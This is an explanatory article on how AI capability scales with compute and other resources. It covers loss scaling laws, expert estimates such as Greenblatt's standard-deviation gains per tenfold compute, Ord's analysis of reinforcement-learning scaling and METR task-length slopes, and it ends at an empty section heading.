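# Expert judgement about scaling exponents: eliciting and checking estimates of how AI capability responds to more resources

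## What is a scaling exponent, and why do experts have to guess it?

A scaling exponent is a number that describes how strongly an outcome responds to a resource such as computing power, data, money or labour. The outcome can be a model's error rate, the length of the tasks it completes, or the pace at which a laboratory finds better algorithms. Forecasts of AI depend heavily on these exponents, because the inputs to AI development grow by factors of ten and a forecaster has to estimate how much the next tenfold increase will change the outcome. Researchers have measured the exponent well for one outcome, the error a language model makes in predicting text. They have no good measurement for most of the outcomes that matter to forecasts, so forecasters rely on the judgement of people who work in the field.

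An outcome Y follows a power law in a resource R if

$$Y = k R^{a}$$

where k is a constant and a is the scaling exponent. Doubling R then multiplies Y by $2^a$, whatever R was to begin with, and a tenfold increase multiplies Y by $10^a$. A tenfold increase is one order of magnitude (OOM), or about 3.32 doublings. To recover the exponent from a stated factor, take the base-2 logarithm of the factor per doubling or the base-10 logarithm of the factor per tenfold.

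| Exponent a | Outcome per doubling | Outcome per tenfold | Resource needed to double the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | × 1.04 | × 1.12 | about × 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | × 1.07 | × 1.26 | about × 1,000 |
| 0.2 | × 1.15 | × 1.58 | × 32 |
| 0.4 | × 1.32 | × 2.5 | × 5.7 |
| 0.7 | × 1.62 | × 5.0 | × 2.7 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 10 | × 2 |
| 1.2 | × 2.30 | × 15.8 | × 1.8 |

An exponent is easy to misjudge when the size of the resource increase is left unstated. "It gets 1.3 times better" means an exponent of 0.38 if the speaker had a doubling in mind and 0.11 if the speaker had a tenfold increase in mind. Small differences between small exponents also matter a lot, because doubling the outcome takes 32 times the resource at an exponent of 0.2 and about a thousand times at 0.1. For outcomes that fall as the resource grows, such as errors, the exponent is negative, but the literature usually drops the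 minus sign.

### Power laws, log-linear responses and the choice of scale

In a log-linear response, each doubling of the resource adds a fixed amount to the outcome instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor. Over a short range, this is nearly indistinguishable from a power law. If an outcome starts at 100 and gains 7.2 from the first doubling, a tenfold increase in the resource raises it to 126 under a power law and 124 under a log-linear response, a gap that ordinary measurement noise would hide. A millionfold increase raises it to 400 under the power law and 243 under the log-linear response.

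Whether a log-linear response or a power law describes the data depends partly on how one scores the outcome. If a score $S$ rises by one point each time resources double, then $2^S$ doubles each time, so the same models follow a power law with an exponent of 1 when scored by $2^S$ instead of $S$.

The size of an exponent also depends on how capability is measured. In an invented example, ten times the training compute takes a model from 90 to 99 percent correct on a test. The exponent is 0.04 for percent correct, but 1 for the error rate, which fell from 10 percent to 1 percent. If the same increase in compute also takes the model from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take four, the exponent for task length is 0.6. If it moves the model from 1,000th to 500th place among human competitors, the exponent for rank is 0.3, though that figure depends on how close together people's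 abilities are at that level. Two people may therefore disagree about whether returns are weak or strong while describing the same two models.

### Three responses that people confuse

Three exponents matter most in forecasts of AI progress, and each joins a different resource to a different outcome.

The response of capability to training compute concerns a single model: how much better it is if its developer spends more arithmetic operations on training it. The response of research speed to experiment compute concerns a research group: how much faster it would find improvements if it had more computing power for trying out ideas, apart from the main training runs. Forecasters often state this as a progress multiplier, the ratio of the new pace of research to the old one. The response of software efficiency to cumulative research effort concerns a whole field, and its exponent has its own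 symbol, r: the number of doublings of efficiency that researchers gain each time the total effort they have ever put in doubles. (Models that combine these pieces often use a CES function, a formula that states how far one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as compute.)

A laboratory that buys ten times as many chips may increase both its training compute and its experiment compute. The better model and the faster research are separate effects with separate exponents, so an estimate of one exponent can't be used for the other.

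Software efficiency feeds back into capability through effective compute, which Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, defines as the physical compute that a given level of performance would require if algorithms had not improved. If better algorithms reach the old result with a third of the operations, a run of 10^25 operations counts as 3 × 10^25. An exponent can differ a good deal depending on whether it is measured against physical or effective compute. If physical compute triples, algorithms also become three times as efficient, and capability on some scale doubles over the same period, the exponent is 0.63 for physical compute and 0.32 for effective compute. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues for keeping efficiency gains out of the definition of compute, because otherwise the baseline of the law shifts with every engineering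 advance. Either convention works as long as the person giving the estimate and the person using it mean the same one.

### What researchers have measured: prediction loss

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how poor its predictions are, so a lower loss is better. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over tokens.

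Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, 2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and fitted power laws to the results. When compute was allocated well, loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.050, so doubling compute cut loss by about 3.4 percent and a tenfold increase cut it by 11 percent. A simpler fit, at a fixed batch size, gave an exponent of 0.057. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute.

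Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters, and used a formula with a floor:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The 2022 estimates were about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, so we can substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and find the N that gives the lowest loss for a given C. At that point αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, N grows as C to the power β/(α+β), and both reducible terms shrink as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). With the unrounded 2022 values, αβ/(α+β) is 0.155.

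*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of exponent in its survey of published values, a loss exponent and an allocation exponent, which states how the best model size grows with the compute budget C. The well-known disagreement was over allocation. Kaplan and colleagues had model size growing as C^0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues as about C^0.50. For ten times the budget, Kaplan and colleagues recommended enlarging the model about 5.5 times and the data 1.8 times, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended enlarging each about threefold. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by comparing Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with Gopher, which had used the same compute on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla performed better across a wide range of tasks.

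Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons for their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues, who had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run and had trained mostly small models. The first reason has not held up. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the Kaplan result on two datasets and traced the gap to the compute used by the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up phase, and optimiser settings that need to change with scale. After correcting these, they agreed closely with Hoffmann and colleagues and found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained most of the gap with algebra alone. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embedding parameters, which translate tokens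 into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song applied that way of counting to the Chinchilla formula over the Kaplan range of sizes and recovered an allocation exponent of 0.74 to 0.78.

They also reconciled the loss exponents, 0.057 in one case and 0.155 to 0.178 in the other. Much of the difference arises because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the total loss, while Hoffmann and colleagues fitted only the reducible part above a floor. In the later refit, which gives an exponent of 0.178 and a floor of 1.82, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. That lowers the total loss by 13 percent for a weak model with a loss of 3.0, an apparent exponent of 0.06, but by only 3 percent for a stronger model with a loss of 2.0, an apparent exponent of 0.014. Someone who measured total loss in small models and extended the line would overestimate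 later reductions in loss severalfold.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their line would eventually have to bend, because two of their fitted laws contradicted each other at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or about 9 × 10^23 operations. They thought this figure was uncertain by an order of magnitude in either direction. Two years later, Gopher was trained with 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which is within that range.

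The refit comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which took 240 data points from a published figure and repeated one of the 2022 paper's three estimation methods. It estimated the two exponents at 0.348 and 0.366. The 2022 paper had given an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent because the optimiser behind the fit had stopped too early. An interval that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs. This case is worth remembering when an expert offers a range, because the published error bars were about fifty times too narrow even though the paper drew on hundreds of controlled experiments.

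The main result has otherwise survived. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that this hardly affected the results. Adding or subtracting a constant number of parameters mattered much more. Across the constants they tried, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, because the same constant changes a small model's parameter count proportionally more than a large one's. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), power laws in compute fit the experimental results with an R² of at least 0.98 once the floor is subtracted.

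Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the Chinchilla formula at Meta on two large grids of training runs. Its average error was about 0.8 percent inside the grids. For runs with both more parameters and more data than the grids contained, the error was 2.5 percent for one grid and 5.2 percent for the other. Their own formula, which lets model size and data interact, cut the 5.2 percent error to 0.7 percent but barely reduced the 2.5 percent error. Errors of this size matter near the floor, because in the refit above a tenfold increase in compute lowers a loss of 2.0 by only 3 percent.

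### Why loss does not settle the exponent for useful capability

Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that someone would have to check whether lower loss brings better performance on relevant tasks, and that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. Lu makes the related point that the law relates changes in loss to changes in compute and does not tie any particular budget to a level of capability.

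The size of Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher depends on the measure. In the refit, Gopher's loss is about 2.00 and Chinchilla's is about 1.97, a difference of a little over 1 percent. On MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, Hoffmann and colleagues reported 67.5 percent for Chinchilla, an improvement of more than 7 percent over Gopher. By the same refit, Chinchilla's better allocation was equivalent to using about 2.3 times as much compute. Each of these figures fairly describes the gain, but none measures the change in how much useful work the model could do.

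Turning a loss law into a forecast of capability requires further quantities, which experts have to guess. In 2023 Epoch AI built a forecast called the Direct Approach on the Chinchilla formula. It estimates how much text a human judge would have to read to tell a model's work reliably from an expert's. If the model can keep up the resemblance for the length of a scientific paper, it can probably do work of that kind. The loss law gives the answer for an ideal statistical judge, but Epoch AI still had to estimate how long the passage must be for the work to count as transformative and how much slower a human judge is than an ideal one. It polled its own staff about the length and used an 80 percent interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. It also drew on a poll for the slowness of human judges, using a median factor of 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290, and described this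 as perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model. The forecast therefore combines a law that errs by a few percent with two guesses that each span a factor of about thirty or more.

Epoch AI first estimated the yearly rate of algorithmic progress by polling its staff. When it could, it replaced the poll with a rate measured in computer vision. It then needed a multiplier for how far progress in vision carries over to other systems, and it polled for that.

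The exponents for research speed and software efficiency are even harder to estimate. To measure how loss scales, an experimenter can train four hundred small models that differ only in size and data. A similar experiment on how research speed responds to experiment compute would require giving comparable research groups different compute budgets and waiting for discoveries. For the effect of cumulative research effort on software efficiency, there is only one history, in which compute, staff and ideas all grew together.

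### Altman's logarithm

The best-known statement about the capability exponent is informal. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He listed the main resources as training compute, data and inference compute (the compute a model uses while it answers). He also cited scaling laws that are accurate over many orders of magnitude.

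As a claim about loss, Altman's statement that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources is wrong over a wide range. If every tenfold increase in compute removed as much loss as the first one, the loss in the Kaplan fit would fall to 13 percent of its starting value after eight tenfold increases, but under the power law it falls only to 40 percent. If intelligence is instead defined as the negative logarithm of the loss, the same power law makes his statement exactly true. Altman also writes that the economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, it would be proportional to resources raised to some fixed exponent. If it grew faster than that, the exponent would rise as resources grew. The logarithm is therefore little evidence about whether returns diminish in any sense that an investor or forecaster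 would care about.

To make a testable claim out of it, someone would have to settle:

- **The resource.** Training compute, data and inference compute may not be interchangeable. If they enter as a weighted combination, the claim needs the weights.
- **What stays fixed.** Compute can be physical or effective, and the comparison can run between models of one family or between models of different years, whose algorithms also differ.
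- **The outcome scale**, chosen before the results come in. With a free choice afterwards, almost any steady improvement can be made logarithmic.
- **The slope**, in points per doubling or per tenfold. Without it, every upward trend counts as a success.
- **The range**, which has to be wide enough to separate a logarithm from a power law with a small exponent. One order of magnitude, as in the example of 126 against 124, will rarely do.
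- **The size of a miss** that would count against the claim.

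## How much more capable does an AI system become with ten times the compute?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a more specific guess than Altman's logarithm, giving a resource, an outcome scale, a slope and a range. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, published in June 2025, he guessed that each tenfold increase in effective compute would let a developer run 3 times as many copies of a system, with each copy working 1.25 times as fast and doing better work. He estimated the gain in quality as a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals, such as a move from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th, or as about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) within a profession. If ability follows a normal distribution, someone one SD above the average is ahead of 84 percent of colleagues.

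| Outcome | Per tenfold | Per doubling | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | × 3 | × 1.39 | 0.48 |
| Speed | × 1.25 | × 1.07 | 0.10 |
| Rank among professionals | × 20 | × 2.5 | 1.30 |
| Skill in SDs | + 1.2 | + 0.36 | none (log-linear) |

Greenblatt wanted these figures for a forecast of the first year after AI systems take over AI research inside a company. His median guess is that better software adds about six OOMs of effective compute in that year. He imagines starting with the equivalent of 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. After six OOMs, he imagines 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, each about 8 OOMs better in rank, or 7.2 SDs more skilled. The forecast applies the slope six times, so an error in the slope matters a good deal. At 0.5 SDs per tenfold increase, the year would add 3 SDs instead of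 7.2.

### What the estimate covers

Greenblatt later clarified that he meant algorithmic progress worth a factor of ten, not ten times as many chips. He also meant the returns once AI systems can fully automate AI research, a condition that mostly raises his estimates. He thought the return was probably substantially lower at 2025 capability levels, and he was sympathetic to a lower figure even after full automation.

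The first condition explains why copies, speed and skill all improve together. Many algorithmic advances make a model cheaper to run or faster without making it smarter, so a developer looking for better algorithms also picks up some of those gains. If the developer put all its effort into skill, Greenblatt would expect perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per tenfold increase instead of 1.2. He would expect less of this from extra hardware. The 1.2 figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much more capable a tenfold larger training run would make a model today.

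Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects the assumption that enough copies of an AI researcher can stand in for a better one. The usual economic model of research makes this assumption, and so implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, with hardware and human staff fixed, the tasks that only humans can do eventually limit the gains from cheaper AI labour, and automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour more thinly. Two forecasters who agree on the gain in effective compute can therefore disagree about its effect, if one assumes it goes to more copies and the other to greater skill.

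### Four anchors, from exams to brains

Greenblatt compared the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (without vision) by converting their percentiles to standard deviations (SDs). GPT-4 gained 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. He estimated that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. The average gain per tenfold increase in effective compute is therefore 1.2 SDs if the ratio was 10 and 0.8 if it was 30. For the SAT alone, it could be as low as 0.3. GPT-4 scored near the top of the verbal GRE scale, which may hide part of its gain on that exam.

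His second comparison uses o1-preview, o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models. OpenAI trained them to work through a problem at length before replying, using reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, each model did about 1 SD better than the one before. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thought a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 was plausible. That again gives about 1 SD per tenfold increase in compute.

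But this was RL compute, which was a small part of the total. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord supposes, for illustration, that between o1 and o3 RL compute rose from 1 percent to 10 percent of the compute used for pretraining (the initial training on text prediction). Total training compute would then have risen by only 9 percent. Attributing the same 1 SD to that increase would give an implausible slope of 27 SDs per tenfold. The o-series results therefore can't be used to estimate how capability responds to total training compute.

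AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself, gives a steeper slope. In one training run, its Elo rating rose from about 2,400 at hour 15, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human, to 4,000 at hour 40, somewhat above the best human. (A 400-point Elo lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning.) If there are 100,000 to a million serious players, that is a gain of up to 1.9 SDs from 2.7 times the compute, or about 4 SDs per tenfold increase. Greenblatt used a range of 2 to 4, and suspected the figure would be closer to 1 if the program couldn't search through possible moves while playing.

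He had several reasons for caution. Comparing hours within one run can make progress look too fast, because the run isn't set up to stop at hour 15. The final, larger version of AlphaGo Zero seemingly needed more compute to reach the same ratings. Go programs also historically took longer to cross the human range than a gain of 4 SDs per tenfold increase in compute would predict. A further reason comes from *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews earlier findings that Elo rises predictably with training compute. One of these, by Jones in 2021, was that the scaling law changes with the size of the game. If the slope differs between small and large boards, there is little reason to expect the slope for Go to apply to AI research.

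The steepest anchor comes from human brains. One SD of brain size goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ, and one SD of brain size is about 12 percent of volume. It takes some 20 such steps to reach a brain ten times as large, so if training compute is proportional to brain volume, the slope is 6 SDs per tenfold. Other assumptions lower it:

- If a tenfold brain corresponds to a tenfold model trained on ten times the data, it stands for a hundredfold increase in compute, and the slope halves to 3.
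- If compute grows with the square of brain volume, because larger brains also have denser connections, the slope is again about 3. Halfway between proportional and square it is about 4 by the same arithmetic, though Greenblatt's post has 5.
- Age and harmful mutations may both shrink the brain and lower IQ, in which case part of the correlation has nothing to do with size.

On the other hand, a larger brain doesn't come with more experience to learn from, whereas developers can scale up data along with the model. The larger problem is that the comparison has to be extrapolated a long way, since people two standard deviations above the average brain size have brains only 1.6 times as large as people two standard deviations below it, a fifth of an order of magnitude. Greenblatt gives the comparison little weight, but he says it raises his best guess somewhat.

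| Anchor | What grew | SDs per tenfold | SDs per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on exams | Effective training compute | 0.3 to 1.9 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in contests | RL compute | about 1 | about 0.3 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Hours within one run | 2 to 4 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Brain size and IQ | Brain volume | 2 to 6 | 0.6 to 1.8 |

The SDs aren't the same unit either. Exam scores give SDs among the people who sit that exam, IQ gives SDs of the general population, and the forecast is about SDs within a profession. Greenblatt acknowledges the mixture and doubts that it makes a large difference compared with his other errors, but it could. If AI researchers varied half as much as people in general do, one SD of the general population would be two SDs of the profession.

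He also made the forecast another way, supposing that AI systems take two years to go from the level of the median employee of an AI company to that of its best few researchers, that this gap is about 3 SDs, and that automated research then packs five years of progress into one. The systems would gain 7.5 SDs in that one year, close to the 7.2 he got from compute. But he chose the two years for illustration, so the agreement only weakly supports 1.2. Only the language-model comparisons involve the kind of system in question, and they centre on about 1 SD.

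### Why rank and standard deviations part above the human range

For a system about 1.5 SDs above the median of a profession, a gain of 1.2 SDs is about the same as a 20-fold gain in rank. For a system at the median, 1.2 SDs improves rank only about fourfold, and near the top it improves rank by far more than 20-fold. This is because a normal distribution thins out faster and faster, so each further SD moves the system past a larger proportion of the people still ahead of it.

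| SDs above the median | Rank in a field of 2 million | Gain in rank over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | |
| 1 | 317,000 | × 3 |
| 2 | 45,500 | × 7 |
| 3 | 2,700 | × 17 |
| 4 | 63 | × 43 |
| 5 | just above 1st | × 110 |

If x is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute and a is a constant, the share of people who are still better than the AI system falls as $10^{-ax}$ in the rank model and roughly as $10^{-(ax)^2}$ in the standard deviation (SD) model. Greenblatt starts his forecast at about 4.5 SDs, just below the best human AI researcher, where a gain of 1.2 SDs improves rank by a factor of about 570. Over six OOMs of effective compute, rank improves by about 26 OOMs in the SD model and 8 in the rank model.

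A rank above first place needs some interpretation. Greenblatt suggests imagining ten Earths and picking the best person on any of them, which would be a tenfold improvement on the best person on one Earth. This is the same as drawing more samples and keeping the best one. According to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), independent sampling gains exactly 400 Elo per tenfold of compute, because if one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, all of the same quality on average, the best of the eleven belongs to the first side with odds of 10 to 1. By this reasoning, a 20-fold gain in rank is worth about 520 Elo, not much more than a system gets by trying ten times and keeping its best result (in tasks where it can tell which result is best). By comparison, AlphaGo Zero's gain, extended to a full tenfold, is about 3,800 Elo.

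Greenblatt thinks the rank model may be the better guide near the top of the human range, where past AI progress has been slower than the SD model would predict, but that it is too pessimistic beyond that range. Using Go as his example, he guesses that the best program one could train today with 10^25 operations would be 3 to 8 orders of magnitude of effective compute past the point at which programs began to beat the best human, and that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. The rank model predicts a program as good as the best player from about 8,000 Earths after 3 orders of magnitude, and from about 25 billion Earths after 8. So the example counts against the rank model only if the true gap is below about 7 orders of magnitude, or if, as Greenblatt suspects, no number of Earths would produce a player who could match the program.

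The SD model's forecast ends at 11 or more SDs above the median, but human variation probably ends at 7 to 9. No person at the forecast level exists for comparison, so the number is meaningful only if some underlying quantity keeps growing in the same way. The practical value of a given number of SDs also varies, and in some fields being far better than the best human may help very little. Greenblatt expects AI research to be different, at least at first, because the best researchers seem to get far more out of the same computing power than the median researcher does.

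### Published curves for reinforcement learning

Ord is more pessimistic. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he pointed out that developers' charts usually plot compute on a logarithmic axis, so their straight lines show steep diminishing returns. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. He argued that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three every year but don't change the slope. He also acknowledged that commercial value may grow much faster than the technical measures.

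Ord's later paper measures slopes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on the AIME over a roughly 100-fold range of compute. In the inference chart, where the extra compute goes to longer reasoning, accuracy climbs from roughly 20 to 80 percent. In the RL chart, it climbs only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord concludes that the RL slope is half as steep, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

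Ord's estimate of 10,000 times the compute is good to a factor of two or three, for one exam and one company's models. A straight line through 33 and 66 percent gives about 4,300. An S-shaped curve, which is more realistic because the score can't pass 100 percent, gives about 11,000. Ord checked his figure against a chart for o3, in which accuracy rises from about 26 to 88 percent over four orders of magnitude of compute. That implies 7,400 on a straight line and 4,500 on an S-curve.

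On the S-curve, ten times the inference compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4, an exponent of 0.6, and ten times the RL compute multiplies them by 2, an exponent of 0.3. Ord finds a similar ratio between models. In OpenAI's charts, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to match it, and o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on two other benchmarks. The GPT-5 result would fit if GPT-5 had ten times the RL training of o3, but OpenAI hasn't published how much either model had.

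Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Two earlier analyses, one of them Jones's study of board games, estimated that matching 100 times the training compute takes 1,000 times the inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, matching the 100-fold increase in training compute from one GPT generation to the next takes a million times the RL compute. This estimate combines two rough ratios from very different settings and depends on them exponentially.

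It also fits poorly with direct evidence on pretraining. The chain implies that ten times the pretraining compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 8. Epoch AI found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 operations. A rise from 50 to 62 percent multiplies the odds by 1.6, or by about 2 after allowing for lucky guesses. That is much closer to Ord's slope for RL than to 8. The tests differ, so their factors may too, but the comparison makes the million look far too high. These are older models, though. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, notes that DeepSeek-R1 and other newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute, and that o1 is missing for lack of a compute estimate.

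Ord's point about cost is stronger. RL could grow quickly because it began as a tiny share of training. Once a developer spends as much on RL as on pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and further increases raise the total almost proportionally. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. In November 2025 Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps from RL, after which gains would no longer be cheap.

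Ord connected the shallow slope to the small amount of information that RL extracts per operation, less than a ten-thousandth of what text prediction provides. But a constant disadvantage shifts a line sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, so the explanation fails as stated. Ord has accepted this correction and offered a partial repair. If the model's answers grow longer in proportion to the number of training rounds, compute grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many rounds, which would halve the slope.

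Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, objected to Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference. Ord's charts cover the rising part of the inference curve, where a model still benefits from thinking longer. Every model eventually reaches a plateau, and more training raises it. GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 when both use a great deal of inference. Grok 4 probably had 10,000 times the RL of its purely pretrained version, so by Ord's rule that version should match Grok 4 if it could think 100 times longer, which Kokotajlo evidently doubted.

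Ord replied that he agreed about the effect and had already described it. In the move from Anthropic's Sonnet 3.6 to the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7, RL brought a modest gain at the same answer length and a larger gain by making it productive for the model to think for about 30 times longer. He claimed that users pay for the second gain every time they run the model. Kokotajlo answered that customers will pay because models that can do longer tasks are worth more, and he expected the next three orders of magnitude of RL to bring at least as much as the last three. Ord doubted that consumers would keep paying more, since they might go from about one dollar a day to ten but were unlikely to go to a thousand.

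By this stage they disagreed mainly about prices. On the technical question, later evidence favours treating the two kinds of compute as complements. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) uses a model's broader capabilities to predict both its starting score and its growth with further computation, fitting separate weights for each. Models with the same starting score can therefore gain different amounts from the same extra computation. If so, a single exponent for RL compute, measured at a fixed answer length, will miss part of RL's benefit.

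### Task length within a single family of models

The nearest thing to a controlled measurement uses the time horizon developed by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* informally compared METR's horizons with Epoch AI's compute estimates and found that ten times the training compute went with about five times the task length, an exponent of 0.70. But models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so part of this slope is due to the algorithms.

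Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, avoided the problem by comparing models within a family. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes that share nearly the same algorithms. They plotted horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes for 30 combinations of model and benchmark, spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. They then fitted lines with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark but a shared slope, which was about 0.454. At that slope, ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks 2.8 times as long, and twice the compute lets it complete tasks 1.37 times as long.

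A single slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation. The Llama models differ in size but all trained on the same text, so their ratios of data to parameters differ. To adjust for this, the study also calculated how much compute a run with the best ratio would have needed to reach the same loss. With this adjustment, a single slope explained 95 percent.

There are good reasons not to lean too hard on 0.454:

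- **Few families.** There are only two, both from 2024 and neither made up of reasoning models. The 30 points are repeated measurements of a handful of models.
- **Indirect horizons.** Whitfill and colleagues inferred most horizons from benchmark scores. They ran METR's own tasks only for Llama, and less carefully than METR normally does.
- **A bend at the top.** The largest models fall below the line. A curve whose slope declines with compute fits better, at 97 percent, so the slope at the frontier could be lower than 0.454.

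Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive. They also used the slope to estimate that algorithms improve by a factor of 3.5 a year, with an interval from about 2 to 37. The interval combines uncertainty about the slope with uncertainty about the growth of horizons, and it is so wide that it rules out few views about how fast algorithms improve.

The within-family and cross-model slopes are at least compatible. Whitfill and colleagues attribute 46 percent of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to compute, a split Tadepalli adopts. Dividing the within-family exponent of 0.454 by compute's share of 0.54 gives a cross-model exponent of 0.84, or about 7 times the task length for ten times the compute, not far from the informal estimate of 5.

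Tadepalli also converts task length into a share of work. He assumes that the hours spent on research tasks of different lengths follow a power law at the long end, with a tail exponent of 1.31 estimated from 96 METR tasks. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs humans. With the slope of 0.454, ten times the compute increases task length 2.8-fold, which would leave a quarter of that work to humans. His range for the tail exponent, 0.52 to 1.87, puts the remainder between 14 and 58 percent. The amount of useful work gained from the same increase in task length can therefore vary widely with how a laboratory's tasks are spread over lengths.

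### Capability indices against compute

An index that combines many tests would be less hostage to any one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such an index from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

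where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50 percent. A model that never took a hard test can still be compared with one that did, through the tests that other models took. Compute appears nowhere in the formula, so a relation between the index and compute would be a finding and not something the method put there.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, cite this index as evidence for the log-linear response, in which capability is linear in the logarithm of compute. They also derive a slope for ordinary tests from the loss laws. If answering a question takes many tokens and each has a small, independent chance of error, the error rate is roughly proportional to the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 90 times the training compute. That figure uses the exponent of 0.155 from the original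 Chinchilla fit. The later refit's exponent of 0.178 would give about 49 times. Nobody measured either figure on a test, and errors are not independent when a reasoning model checks its own work.

The current slope of the index itself is hard to estimate because Epoch AI, which publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, has little compute data for closed models, especially recent ones. A rough, indirect estimate is possible using task length. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit of their scale, so the 2.8-fold gain in task length per tenfold increase in compute from Whitfill and colleagues corresponds to 0.28 units. Epoch AI sets the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On that scale, 0.28 units is about 7 or 8 points per tenfold increase in compute, or a little over 2 points per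 doubling.

Frontier scores have risen much faster than hardware growth alone would predict at that slope. Epoch AI's data to September 2026 show the best score rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. At 7 or 8 points per tenfold increase, 14 points a year would require effective compute to grow by roughly 50 to 120 times a year, but Greenblatt's figure for 2025 was about 15 times. Perhaps reasoning models gain more from each tenfold increase than the 2024 model families did, or algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, or one of the conversions is wrong. Outsiders can't tell which without compute figures for the closed models.

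## How much faster or slower would AI research go with more or less compute?

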